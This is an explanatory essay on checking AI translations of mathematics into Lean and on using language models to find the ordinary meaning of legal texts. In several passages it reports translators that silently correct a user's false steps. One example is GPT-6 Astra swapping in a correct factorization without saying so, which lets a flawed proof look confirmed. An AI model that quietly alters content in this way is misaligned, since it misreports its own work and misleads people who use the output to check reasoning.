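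This fits what happened with Astra and Opus. GPT-5.2 gave very different grades to essentially identical translations by the two models, in one case 10 and 2. For nine pairs with different grades, Lean proved the two statements equivalent.

A judge can also be far too lenient. In spring 2026, researchers at Meta announced that they had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. They had checked faithfulness mostly with other models. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who then examined the results. For one book, Meta's paper reported that 56% of the statements had been translated, but one of these users couldn't find a single statement without a fatal error. These forum comments aren't a systematic audit and concern only some of the books, but if that user is even roughly right, the judges failed badly on that book.

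### Proofs of equivalence

A more rigorous check compares the new translation with one that people already trust. If Lean can prove each statement from the other, the two have the same truth conditions. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 183 pairs of accepted translations and proved 113 equivalent, including 67 pairs with different wording. The other 70 remain undecided, because failing to find a proof doesn't show that none exists. The method also needs a trusted translation, which a new text won't have.

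A deeper difficulty is that truth conditions can't tell theorems apart. A mathematical theorem is true in every circumstance, so any two theorems entail each other. Once somebody has proved the real theorem about maxima (A) and its trivial cousin (C), Lean will accept a proof that A holds if and only if C does. Zhang and colleagues reduce the problem by requiring each proof to use the statement it starts from. If a proof uses one statement to reach another in a few steps, the two probably have much the same content.

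Mohammad and Sheikh check a Lean translation of a theorem without needing a trusted translation. A model writes test statements, some of which should follow from the English theorem and some of which shouldn't, and a prover checks which of them follow from the Lean translation. In one case, the English theorem was that a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there, and the translation had left out the word "closed". A test statement about the function 1/x exposed the mistake, because 1/x is continuous on the open interval from 0 to 1 but not uniformly continuous there.

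To measure how well this works, they built a collection of more than 2,100 pairs of English and Lean statements, and altered over half of the Lean statements by fixed rules, such as dropping a condition or swapping "for every" and "there is". With the threshold set to give false alarms on 3% of the faithful translations, the method caught 89.6% of the altered ones. A model judge caught 63.3%, and testing whether a prover could prove the statement caught 41.2%. (The paper's abstract attributes the 41.2% to checking whether the statement compiles, but that check caught 11.4%.) Errors made by rule may be easier to find than real ones, but on 384 translations produced by a model, the method agreed with experts nearly as well as the experts agreed with each other.

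Theorems entail one another, which is a problem here too. Since A and C are both true, each entails every true test statement and neither entails a false one. A perfect prover would find no difference between them. C would even count as faithful under the paper's definition, which requires only provable equivalence. The method can separate the two only because its prover stops after 30 seconds, by which time it may have derived a consequence from A but not from C. Mohammad and Sheikh expect stronger provers to make the method more accurate. Stronger provers should help with false translations such as B, but they could make true but irrelevant ones such as C harder to catch.

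### Matching the parts

Feng and colleagues ask a model for an explanation instead of a verdict. The model has to link each phrase of the English text to the piece of Lean that expresses it, and mark each link as faithful or not. If a condition appears in only one of the two texts, its link has nothing at the other end. In the vector space exercise, the phrase that allows real or complex scalars would be linked to Lean code that allows only complex ones, which would make the error easy to see. The check would also catch C, because the order of "for every" and "there is" doesn't match.

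So far, models are poor at finding defects in these translations. Four experts annotated 460 translations with nearly 5,000 links. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models at finding defects, scored 47.8 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of real defects it found with the share of its reports that were right. It found every defect in only about a third of the faulty translations. The measure is strict, since a model gets only partial credit for marking a longer stretch of text than the experts did. The experts' own annotations also changed noticeably when a second expert revised them. The most worrying result, which partial credit can't explain, is that Astra failed to make the right link 68.6% of the time when a defect depended on the surrounding text or on the definitions behind the Lean code.

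The researchers also made 146 items without the surrounding text. In 85 of these, whether the translation was faithful depended on the missing text. Astra recognized only 28.2% of those 85 as impossible to decide. Models had the same trouble with contract clauses whose definitions were missing.

None of these checks can replace the others. A proof of equivalence is firm evidence when it uses the statements in a relevant way, but such a proof often can't be found. A test statement can produce a definite counterexample. A model judge can produce a verdict in any case, and a list of matched parts gives a human reviewer a starting point.

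### Translators that repair mistakes

People also want to use Lean to check reasoning that might be wrong, which requires a translation that keeps any mistakes. If a student writes that 2x = 16 follows from 2x + 3 = 17, a translator that writes 2x = 14 instead hides the error that the check was meant to find.

Cornish and colleagues tested this with 12,784 steps from correct solutions to mathematics problems. They had a model alter each step to make it false, translated both versions, and had a prover try to prove or refute each translation. A faithful translation of a false step should also be false, so if the prover can prove it, the translator has silently corrected the step.

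In one example, a step assumed that 3ˣ = 5, and the alteration changed a 45 to a 51. A specialized translator called Kimina correctly treated x as a real number in the original step but made it a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an assumption that can't be true, so the false step became provable.

All four specialized translators often corrected false steps, and the ones that were best at translating correct steps did so most often. Cornish and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of training them to produce provable Lean statements. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, corrected false steps much less often.

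When this test detects an error, the error is almost certainly real, but a good score proves little. Cornish and colleagues point out that a translator could get a perfect score by turning every correct step into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1, even though this would lose all the content.

Whole proofs are harder to translate. Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, changed one number or symbol in a written proof and asked seven systems to translate it. Among outputs that clearly contained either the changed version or the original, five of the systems kept the change only 6.3% of the time on average. The other two, which were built specially for translating proofs, kept it 41.8% and 26.1% of the time, so they still restored the original more often than not. In one case, the altered proof rewrote 4 as 5², but the translation had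 2².

The prompts make this less damning than it sounds. They required Lean that compiles, and a proof with a false step normally won't, so a system couldn't both follow the altered text and meet that requirement. A cooperative reader would restore 2² for someone who had made a slip, but doing so is wrong when the person wants to know whether the proof is right. The prompts didn't specify which case applied.

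### A proved theorem and its written proof

Lean accepts any valid proof of a statement. Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, illustrate this with the proposition in Euclid's *Elements* that if two angles of a triangle are equal, the sides opposite them are also equal. Euclid supposes that one side is longer, cuts it down to the length of the other, and derives a contradiction. A much shorter Lean proof compares the triangle with its own mirror image. Both establish the proposition, but only a translation of Euclid's steps can show whether his argument works.

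Mao and colleagues therefore set conditions on the proof as well as the statement. The translator must divide the whole written proof into pieces that each contain a single assertion. Every assertion and assumption needs a faithful formal counterpart, the formal steps must follow the order of the written proof, and any proposition that Euclid cites must appear before the step that relies on it. Scripts can check the coverage, order and citations, but human experts have to judge whether each piece means the same as its formal counterpart. With this method, the researchers translated the first three books of the *Elements* and found at least 52 gaps in the proofs, including two mistakes in the English edition's citations. Here translation did supply missing precision, because it exposed steps that readers had been filling in for themselves.

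Bastounis and colleagues raise the same issue about a far more famous proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, points out that OpenAI also released a formal proof in Lean. The theorem is therefore proved and machine-checked, and Bastounis and colleagues accept it. They ask whether the Lean proof also guarantees that the long paper OpenAI wrote for human readers is correct.

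In one simple example, a user gave GPT-6 Astra a proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and asked for the argument in Lean. The user's proof relied on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it equals −1 at x = 0, while p(0) = 1. Astra used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. The theorem is true, but a user who took the Lean proof as confirmation of the original proof would be mistaken.

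In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma concerns an equation with a known function F and an unknown solution, written N⁻¹F. It puts a limit on the size of the solution and its derivatives. Write ‖G‖ₘ for the largest value that a function G or any of its derivatives up to order m takes. The two versions of the lemma are

paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Cₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ Kₘ ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

where Cₘ and Kₘ are constants that don't depend on F. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses four extra derivatives of F and the Lean proof uses five. The Lean version is weaker, because it needs to know more about F to reach the same conclusion. The difference comes from the method. Both proofs add up infinitely many terms, one for each pair of whole numbers, and have to show that the total is finite. In the paper, the terms shrink like the third power of the distance from zero, while the Lean proof uses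 an extra derivative to make them shrink like the fourth.

A second, larger discrepancy involves a bound on the effect of pressure. The paper's bound uses only a measure of the size of the difference between two velocities. The corresponding Lean result also depends on how steeply that difference changes from place to place, and its proof uses a different argument.

Neither example shows a mistake in the paper, and Bastounis and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether its argument is correct. F is smooth, so it has derivatives of every order, and the weaker lemma was evidently enough for the Lean proof of the theorem. But they do establish that Lean hasn't checked the lemma as the paper states it. Mathematicians who want to reuse that lemma, or learn the method, still need someone to review the written proof.

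The paper goes too far when it suggests that this kind of verification may offer "no confidence" in the written argument. Someone who knows that the theorem is true, and that a closely related lemma holds with five derivatives, has more reason to trust the argument than someone who knows neither. It is also encouraging that Astra described both discrepancies within four minutes when asked to look for them in each of these passages. This task was much easier than the tests by Feng and colleagues, though, because the researchers told Astra where to look.

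### Is perfect translation impossible?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem of their own. Their summary of it, that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem, is easy to misread.

Imagine a textbook with a numbered list of polynomials that have whole-number coefficients. The author picks one, p(n, x₁, …, xₖ), and defines N as the smallest natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. Next the author defines r = 1/(N + 1) and remarks that obviously

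(r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1

This holds for every number r. But there may be no such N, and then r isn't a number. Suppose the polynomial is x₁ + x₂ − n. For every n, the equation has the solution x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, so N doesn't exist.

A translation can still compile, because Mathlib's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. With this function, N becomes 0 and r becomes 1, and Lean verifies the formula for a number that the textbook never defined. The same problem arises with the inverse of a matrix that isn't invertible.

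The researchers think a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark when N doesn't exist. They prove that if the polynomials have at least nine unknowns besides n, no algorithm can decide for every polynomial whether N exists. Even an algorithm that could solve the halting problem (deciding whether any given program ever stops), which Alan Turing showed no algorithm can do, would fail. With more elaborate definitions of N, they obtain a series of ever harder problems, and a translator for all of them would have to solve the whole series.

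The result depends on the strong assumptions that the translator handles every text of this kind, always gives an answer, and is never wrong. The theorem does not apply to a translator that can reply "I can't tell whether this number exists", or to one that is right about every text people actually write but fails on some that nobody will ever write.

The difficulty also probably has little to do with translation. Bastounis and colleagues call the remark ambiguous, but it has only one meaning and presupposes that N exists. An author who wrote the definition in logical symbols from the start would face the same question, and so would a human translator. The translator can simply write "if N exists, then (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1", or leave a marked gap where the proof that N exists should go. Either would be more faithful than refusing, since the textbook's author did make a claim.

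The theorem rules out a program that would correctly certify or reject every possible mathematical text. It implies very little about ordinary texts, because authors who define a number can usually show that it exists. It doesn't give an error rate or suggest that GPT-6 Astra's translations of the 227 textbook statements are unreliable.

### Choosing what to prove

Translating a statement faithfully into a formal language doesn't ensure that it was the right statement to translate. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that OpenAI's proof seems eligible for a million-dollar prize, but only through "a controversial loophole". A loophole satisfies the wording of a rule without serving its purpose. Lean can confirm that the theorem is true, but people have to decide whether it is the one the prize was meant for.

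The choice matters even more for software, where nobody has spent decades discussing what the theorem should be. Kleppmann predicts that AI will make it cheap to prove programs correct, and would rather have AI-written code with a proof than handwritten code without one. "Correct" here means that the program has a property that a person or model has written in a formal language, so the proof's value depends on that property.

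The owner of the online shop whose payments kept timing out might ask for a retry module with a proof that no customer is ever charged twice. A module that never charges anyone has this property. The owner could ask for a proof that every order leads to exactly one charge, but then someone has to define "charge". If the definition counts the confirmations the shop receives, a module can meet the requirement and still take a customer's money twice, because in this shop the payment often goes through while the confirmation gets lost. The proof would be valid, and the translation would be faithful to the definition. To find the mistake, someone would have to read the definition and know how the shop's payments fail.

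## Can a model settle what a law means?

Like the owner of the online shop, legislatures can define a term only in other words, and they leave most words undefined. Courts apply a statute's definition even where it sounds odd. If a term isn't defined, American judges usually look for its ordinary meaning, which *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes as what the text would communicate to an ordinary reader.

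Ordinary meaning isn't quite the same as literal meaning. In a well-known puzzle, a rule bans vehicles from a park. An ambulance is literally a vehicle, but many readers would infer that the rule's drafters didn't mean to stop one from reaching an injured visitor. A court has to decide how much of that inference counts as part of the law's meaning.

To interpret a law, judges mostly rely on their own sense of the language, dictionaries, and rules of thumb called canons. During one Supreme Court argument, Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that polling 100 ordinary speakers of English might be more useful. Courts can't easily run a poll for every disputed word, but a chatbot answers in seconds, so some judges and scholars have wondered whether it could substitute for a poll.

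### A trampoline and a robbery

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, a landscaper who had installed an in-ground trampoline wanted his insurer to cover a claim over a child's injury. His policy covered "landscaping" but didn't define the word, as Justia's *Circuit Judge Proposes Using AI-Powered LLMs to Interpret Legal Texts* explains. An insurance policy is a contract rather than a law, but American courts look for ordinary meaning in both. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked ChatGPT what "landscaping" meant, and in May 2024 he described doing so in a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the outcome.

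Newsom argued that models train on everything from novels to gossip magazines and comment threads, so they can predict how ordinary people use words. According to AEI's *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings*, he wanted courts only to consider models as a source of "additional datapoints" alongside dictionaries and canons. The meaning of "landscaping" didn't decide the case, because the landscaper's insurance application, which counted as part of the policy, said he didn't install playground equipment.

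Newsom returned to the idea that September in *United States v. Deleon*, where the question was whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" the cashier. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Sequel’ Concurrence on AI Use in Legal Interpretation* (2024) reports that this time Newsom asked the models the same question several times. The wording of the answers varied, but The Decoder says that they consistently described force applied through bodily contact or a device. Newsom thought the variation might be a good sign, since people's answers vary too.

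Other judges have consulted chatbots. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* describes an animal-cruelty case in which Judge Joshua Deahl of the D.C. Court of Appeals asked ChatGPT whether it is harmful to leave a dog in a car for over an hour on a 98-degree day. He was testing a claim about common knowledge, not the meaning of a word. Waldon and colleagues list judges in Colombia, India and Pakistan who used chatbots to interpret law. The practice is still unsettled in American courts. In August 2026, Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* examined whether courts can use models this way.

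### What is a chatbot's answer evidence of?

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, think a model asked for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" probably imitates what people have written about words, such as dictionary entries and forum arguments. It doesn't count how people used the word in its training text. People are often wrong about their own usage, so the model's answer is not the kind of evidence Newsom had in mind.

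The training text may not represent ordinary speakers. Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert argue on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy that OpenAI discloses too little about its data for anyone to tell whose English the data reflects. Curl, Henderson and colleagues (2025) add in *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* that private interests shape the models. A company can change how its chatbot explains a word, and may later be a party to a case about that word.

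Pruss and Allen dispute that a model would make judging more objective, because somebody still has to choose the model, the question and the passage to ask about. A judge who wants a particular result can try several combinations. Waldon and colleagues showed how easy this is by making very small changes to Newsom's questions and getting the opposite answers.

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) conclude that models aren't yet fit for use in judges' chambers. As Purushothama and colleagues summarize the argument, models don't answer consistently, and nobody has shown that their answers measure what people understand.

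The objections about training text undermine Newsom's explanation of why a chatbot's answers should reflect ordinary meaning, but they don't show that the answers are wrong. If the answers reliably matched what people say in polls, a court could have some use for them even without knowing why.

### Comparing models with people

Purushothama and colleagues tested this with 138 short scenarios based on real insurance policies. In one, a policy covers damage to a car and its accessories, and an accident damages a GPS device inside the car. In an earlier study, more than 1,300 Americans had judged whether such claims were covered, with about 30 judgments per scenario.

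The researchers put each scenario to 15 models, wording the question in nine ways. For example, they asked whether the person was covered, "yes or no" or "no or yes". They also asked whether the person was *not* covered, and whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement. These changes should not affect the verdict. The table shows four of the models. The first column of figures shows how often each model predicted the majority's verdict, using whichever wording best matched people's judgments.

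| Model | Majority verdict predicted | Same verdict on at least seven of nine wordings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83% | 125 of 138 scenarios |
| Llama 70B, instruction-tuned | 79% | 80 of 138 |
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 67% | 93 of 138 |
| OLMo-2 7B, instruction-tuned | 64% | 30 of 138 |
| Always answering "covered" | 61% | – |

These figures overstate the models' accuracy, because the researchers used people's answers to set the cut-off between a model's "covered" and "not covered". Even so, the researchers conclude that the evidence for using models "spectacularly fails to meet the burden of proof". All nine wordings produced the same verdict in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario.

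GPT-4 was more consistent than that last figure suggests. It gave the same verdict for all nine wordings in only five scenarios, but at least seven of its nine answers agreed in 91% of scenarios. One of the nine questions asked whether the model disagreed that someone was not covered, which the researchers admit is hard for people too. Still, even without the four most troublesome wordings, its verdicts were unanimous in only a third of the scenarios.

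The smaller Llama model shows why consistency isn't enough. It was more consistent than the larger one, but it answered "not covered" in all 138 scenarios when asked the plain yes-or-no question.

The wording of the prompt may partly explain one of GPT-4's worst errors. In that case, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. Her insurance policy covers a sudden flow of water "from an internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, while only 17% of people did. The prompt told GPT-4 to consider only how people would understand "internal source", and a bathtub surely is one. The people probably also took into account that paint isn't water.

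### How accurate are judges?

Purushothama and colleagues argue that a tool that is wrong one time in six defeats its purpose. Whether they are right depends on how often judges miss the ordinary meaning. For *Traditional and Computational Canons*, Martínez (2025) asked 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 other people to interpret the disputed words in 180 real cases where a judge claimed to follow the plain meaning. About three-quarters of participants tended to agree on one interpretation, and the courts had chosen that interpretation in four cases out of five.

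The best models were about as accurate as the judges, measured by how often they agreed with the majority of non-lawyers. GPT-4 agreed with that majority on 78% of the items, and on 83% of those with a clear majority. But a second opinion of equal accuracy helps a judge only if it is wrong on different cases. If a chatbot and a judge make the same mistakes, consulting the chatbot will only make the judge more confident in them.

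Jonathan Choi, a law professor, tested rewording on a larger scale. According to Purushothama and colleagues, he had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract disputes that Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman had used to argue for consulting models. The probabilities that models assigned to the two possible answers varied considerably between paraphrases.

*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) replies that Choi should have measured how often the verdict flips, because that is what a court needs to know. This is a fair point, since a model whose probability of "covered" ranges from 60% to 95% always favours the policyholder, while the verdict of one that ranges from 45% to 55% depends on the phrasing, even though its probabilities vary less. Purushothama and colleagues did count verdicts, though, and found many flips. They also point out that some of Choi's machine-written paraphrases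 changed the wording substantially, so part of the variation may have been justified.

Most of the models in these experiments are old. Purushothama and colleagues deliberately chose models with little training beyond text prediction and instruction-following, because Newsom's argument rests on the size of the training data. Their study is therefore a good test of his argument but a poor guide to current chatbots. Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider have since tested GPT-5 on similar scenarios with new human judgments. With reasoning switched on, the model largely overcame sensitivity to rewording, the problem critics had demonstrated most often. But its answers still didn't match people's closely enough, which is the more important problem.

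### Turning a rule into a program

Courts also have to apply whole rules to facts, and in principle a program could do this. Since the 1980s, researchers in Britain, Canada and the United States have encoded legal rules in languages such as Prolog, which derives conclusions from facts and rules. A language model could write such a program or supply it with the facts of each case.

The rule in *Deleon* shows what this would and wouldn't settle. It comes from the federal sentencing guidelines, which give each crime a numerical level and add two levels to a robbery if the robber physically restrained someone to carry it out:

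if physically_restrained(victim), then level = level + 2

Suppose a robber with no criminal record is at level 25 before this step, where the recommended sentence is 57 to 71 months. He moves to level 27, where the range is 70 to 87 months, only if the condition is true. The program will always do this addition correctly, but someone has to tell it whether pointing a gun at a cashier makes the condition true.

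The guidelines do define the term, as forcible restraint "such as by being tied, bound, or locked up". A programmer can't simply turn this into a list of three cases, because "such as" leaves the list open. One faithful-looking translation requires contact or a device:

physically_restrained(v) = held(v) or tied(v) or locked_up(v)

Another adds "or kept_still_by_threat(v)". Both programs run, but they produce different sentences for the robber. The models' answers to Newsom favoured the first program. The court nevertheless applied the two-level increase, because its earlier decisions had already adopted the broader reading. Even a model that identified the ordinary meaning perfectly would have produced the wrong program for that court.

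As with translations into Lean, the formal part guarantees only that the answer follows from the translation somebody wrote. A sensible translator would leave a disputed condition for a person to decide and record. That would leave the person little to decide in a tax rule that is mostly arithmetic, but in *Deleon* the whole argument was about the disputed condition.

Models that apply the law directly, without a program, must settle such questions themselves. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme gave commercial models summaries of cases and asked which side should win. According to Purushothama and colleagues, the models sometimes gave different answers to identical prompts. Newer models probably apply rules better, since *Generative Gap Filling* notes that rankings on LegalBench, a large collection of legal tasks, mostly follow models' general ability. *Judge AI* (2026) compares models with human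 judges and law students and calls the models formalist, meaning that they stick closely to legal rules, but this is an advantage only where the rule has a settled meaning.

### An unstable model or an unsettled law?

Lee and Egbert put Newsom's trampoline question to ChatGPT 100 times. They report on The Volokh Conspiracy that it answered yes 68 times and no 18 times, and that the other 14 answers said it depended on conditions. It is tempting to read this as a poll in which 68% of English speakers call the job landscaping. But the split depends partly on a setting called temperature, which controls how much randomness the program uses when it picks tokens. If a model gives "yes" probability p and "no" the rest, then at temperature T the program picks "yes" with probability

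p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

Suppose p, the model's probability of answering yes, is 0.7. At a temperature of 1, about 70 answers in 100 will be yes. At 0.5, about 84 will be, and at 2, about 60. The share changes with the temperature even though people's use of "landscaping" stays the same.

A model can also give consistent answers to questions on which people disagree. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 500 people and 26 models about 25 quantities that the law leaves to judgment, such as how many minutes a typical traffic stop should take. About half the people gave a reasonable figure and the rest an ideal one. The models gave only reasonable figures, answering each question 20 times without explanation. Their answers mostly fell within the range of people's answers but varied less. Sometimes a model treated a flexible standard as a fixed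 rule. The models' answers also tended to favour governments and companies, and to be closer to those of white, male, older and more educated people. A judge who saw 20 nearly identical answers might conclude that the law was clear, when a jury could reasonably have disagreed.

*Generative Gap Filling* argues that a model's uncertainty can be measured, so courts can decide when to be sceptical. This would help if the uncertainty matched people's disagreement. In the insurance scenarios, with the wording that worked best, GPT-4's probabilities explained 60% of the variation in how many people thought a claim was covered. The figure was 52% for the larger Llama model and at most 27% for any other model. So there is a partial match, but a court would need a poll to find out whether it held for a new word.

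*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that Newsom's question assumes that there is one correct answer and that a model can supply it, and that most critics have attacked only the second assumption. Some tests now allow for questions that have no single correct answer. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a new model, uses a LegalBench task with 138 insurance claims, in which "it's ambiguous" is the right answer wherever people disagreed strongly.

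Ambiguity matters in court because the law has rules for resolving it. Many American courts read an ambiguous insurance clause in the policyholder's favour, and a truly ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's. If people split evenly over whether installing a trampoline is landscaping, a landscaper may win his insurance case because of that disagreement. He would lose if the court relied on a chatbot that answered "no" every time.
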